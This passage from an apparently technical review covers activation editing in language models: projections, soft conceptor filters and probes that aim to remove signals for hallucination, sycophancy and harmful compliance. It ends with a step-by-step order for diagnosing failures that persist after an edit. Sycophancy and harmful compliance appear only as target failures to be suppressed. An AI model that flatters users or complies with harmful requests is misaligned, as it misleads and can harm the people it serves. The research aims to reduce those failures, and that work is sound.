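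It is therefore unclear how often models rebuild signals for hallucination, sycophancy or harmful compliance. Aamir and Bin Adil projected the direction out at every layer, so rebuilding along the same direction cannot explain the failures that remained. Either the signal returned in another direction, or the model relied on something else from the start.

To test for rebuilding, researchers can edit one layer and then train a new probe at each later layer. If the signal is absent just after the edit but readable a few layers later, they should extend the edit to those layers. They could instead edit only a late layer, but by then the signal may already have affected other parts of the activation.

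### Filters that shrink a signal without erasing it

Some edits only weaken a direction. If an edit reduces the component along that direction to a tenth of its size on every input, a new probe can recover the same score by making its weight on that component ten times as large. A projection sets the component to zero on every input, and no new weight can undo that.

Razdan and Balamurugan studied a soft filter called a conceptor complement. It starts with the average activation for a behaviour and multiplies the deviation from that average, along each main direction i, by

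g_i = β / (1 + α²λ_i)

where λ_i is the variance of the behaviour's activations along that direction, α controls how strongly the filter shrinks high-variance directions, and β scales everything up or down. The multiplier is never zero, so the filter can always be reversed, which explains why new probes read the behaviours as accurately after filtering as before.

The researchers generated text with α = 0.05 and β = 2. At this setting, the full edit enlarged every deviation by a factor of at least about 1.66, because the doubling outweighed the filter's reduction. They compared answers from the full edit with those from an edit that kept the doubling but left out the filter. The text differed in 285 of 480 pairs, but the filter did not consistently reduce the target behaviours, which included sycophancy and hallucination.

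A soft filter can still reduce failures, because the model's later weights can't adjust to it as a new probe does. Suppose a failure occurs whenever a component is above 1. A filter that keeps 30% of the component reduces 2 to 0.6, which prevents the failure, but reduces 5 only to 1.5, so the strongest cases still fail. The per-image caption edits usually shrank components in this way too, which may explain some of the caption errors that remained.

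To detect a soft filter, researchers can apply the edit twice to the same activation and check whether the second application changes anything.

### An order for diagnosing a residual failure

Several of these causes can occur together, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort and change one thing at a time. Before testing, researchers should confirm that the edit is a projection and gather inputs that the unedited model handles well, so that they can measure any loss of performance on them at every step.

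1. Probe again within each context. Train new probes on the edited activations, separately for each context because a pooled probe can miss the signal, and test them on new examples. If the new probes work, the projection has missed a failure mode or left a copy of the signal.
2. Raise the rank. Add the directions found in each context, and compare the result with removing a random subspace of the same rank. If failures fall only with the chosen directions, the original projection was too narrow.
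3. Edit later layers. Check whether the signal returns after the edited layer, and extend the projection if it does. If failures continue even though no probe can find the signal at any layer, hold later components at their original outputs to test for compensation. If that makes no difference either, the model probably relies on something other than the removed signal.
4. Try a gate and a nonlinear edit. Adjust the strength of each edit until it causes the same collateral damage as the best fixed projection, and only then compare the failures that remain.

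Raising the rank has worse side effects when a harmful direction overlaps with a useful one. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates these effects exactly for two directions with a cosine of ρ. An ordinary projection that removes one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is only 19% when ρ is 0.9. A tilted projection can remove the first direction and leave the second unchanged, but it must magnify some activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. If useful answers get worse as the rank rises, this overlap is a likely reason, and a gate may work better than removing more directions.

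The comparison in the last step can mislead if the edits do different amounts of damage. Suppose a fixed projection leaves 15% of the original failures and spoils 2% of good answers, while a gated edit leaves 10% and spoils 6%. The gated edit removes more failures, but a fixed projection of higher rank might leave only 9% while also spoiling 6%. The improvement from 15% to 10% would then be due to allowing more damage rather than to the gate.

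If a nonlinear edit outperforms a linear one at equal damage, the result is more informative when nonlinear probes had already found a signal that linear probes could not. Each study described here covers only part of this sequence, so none tested all of it on hallucination, sycophancy or harmful compliance.
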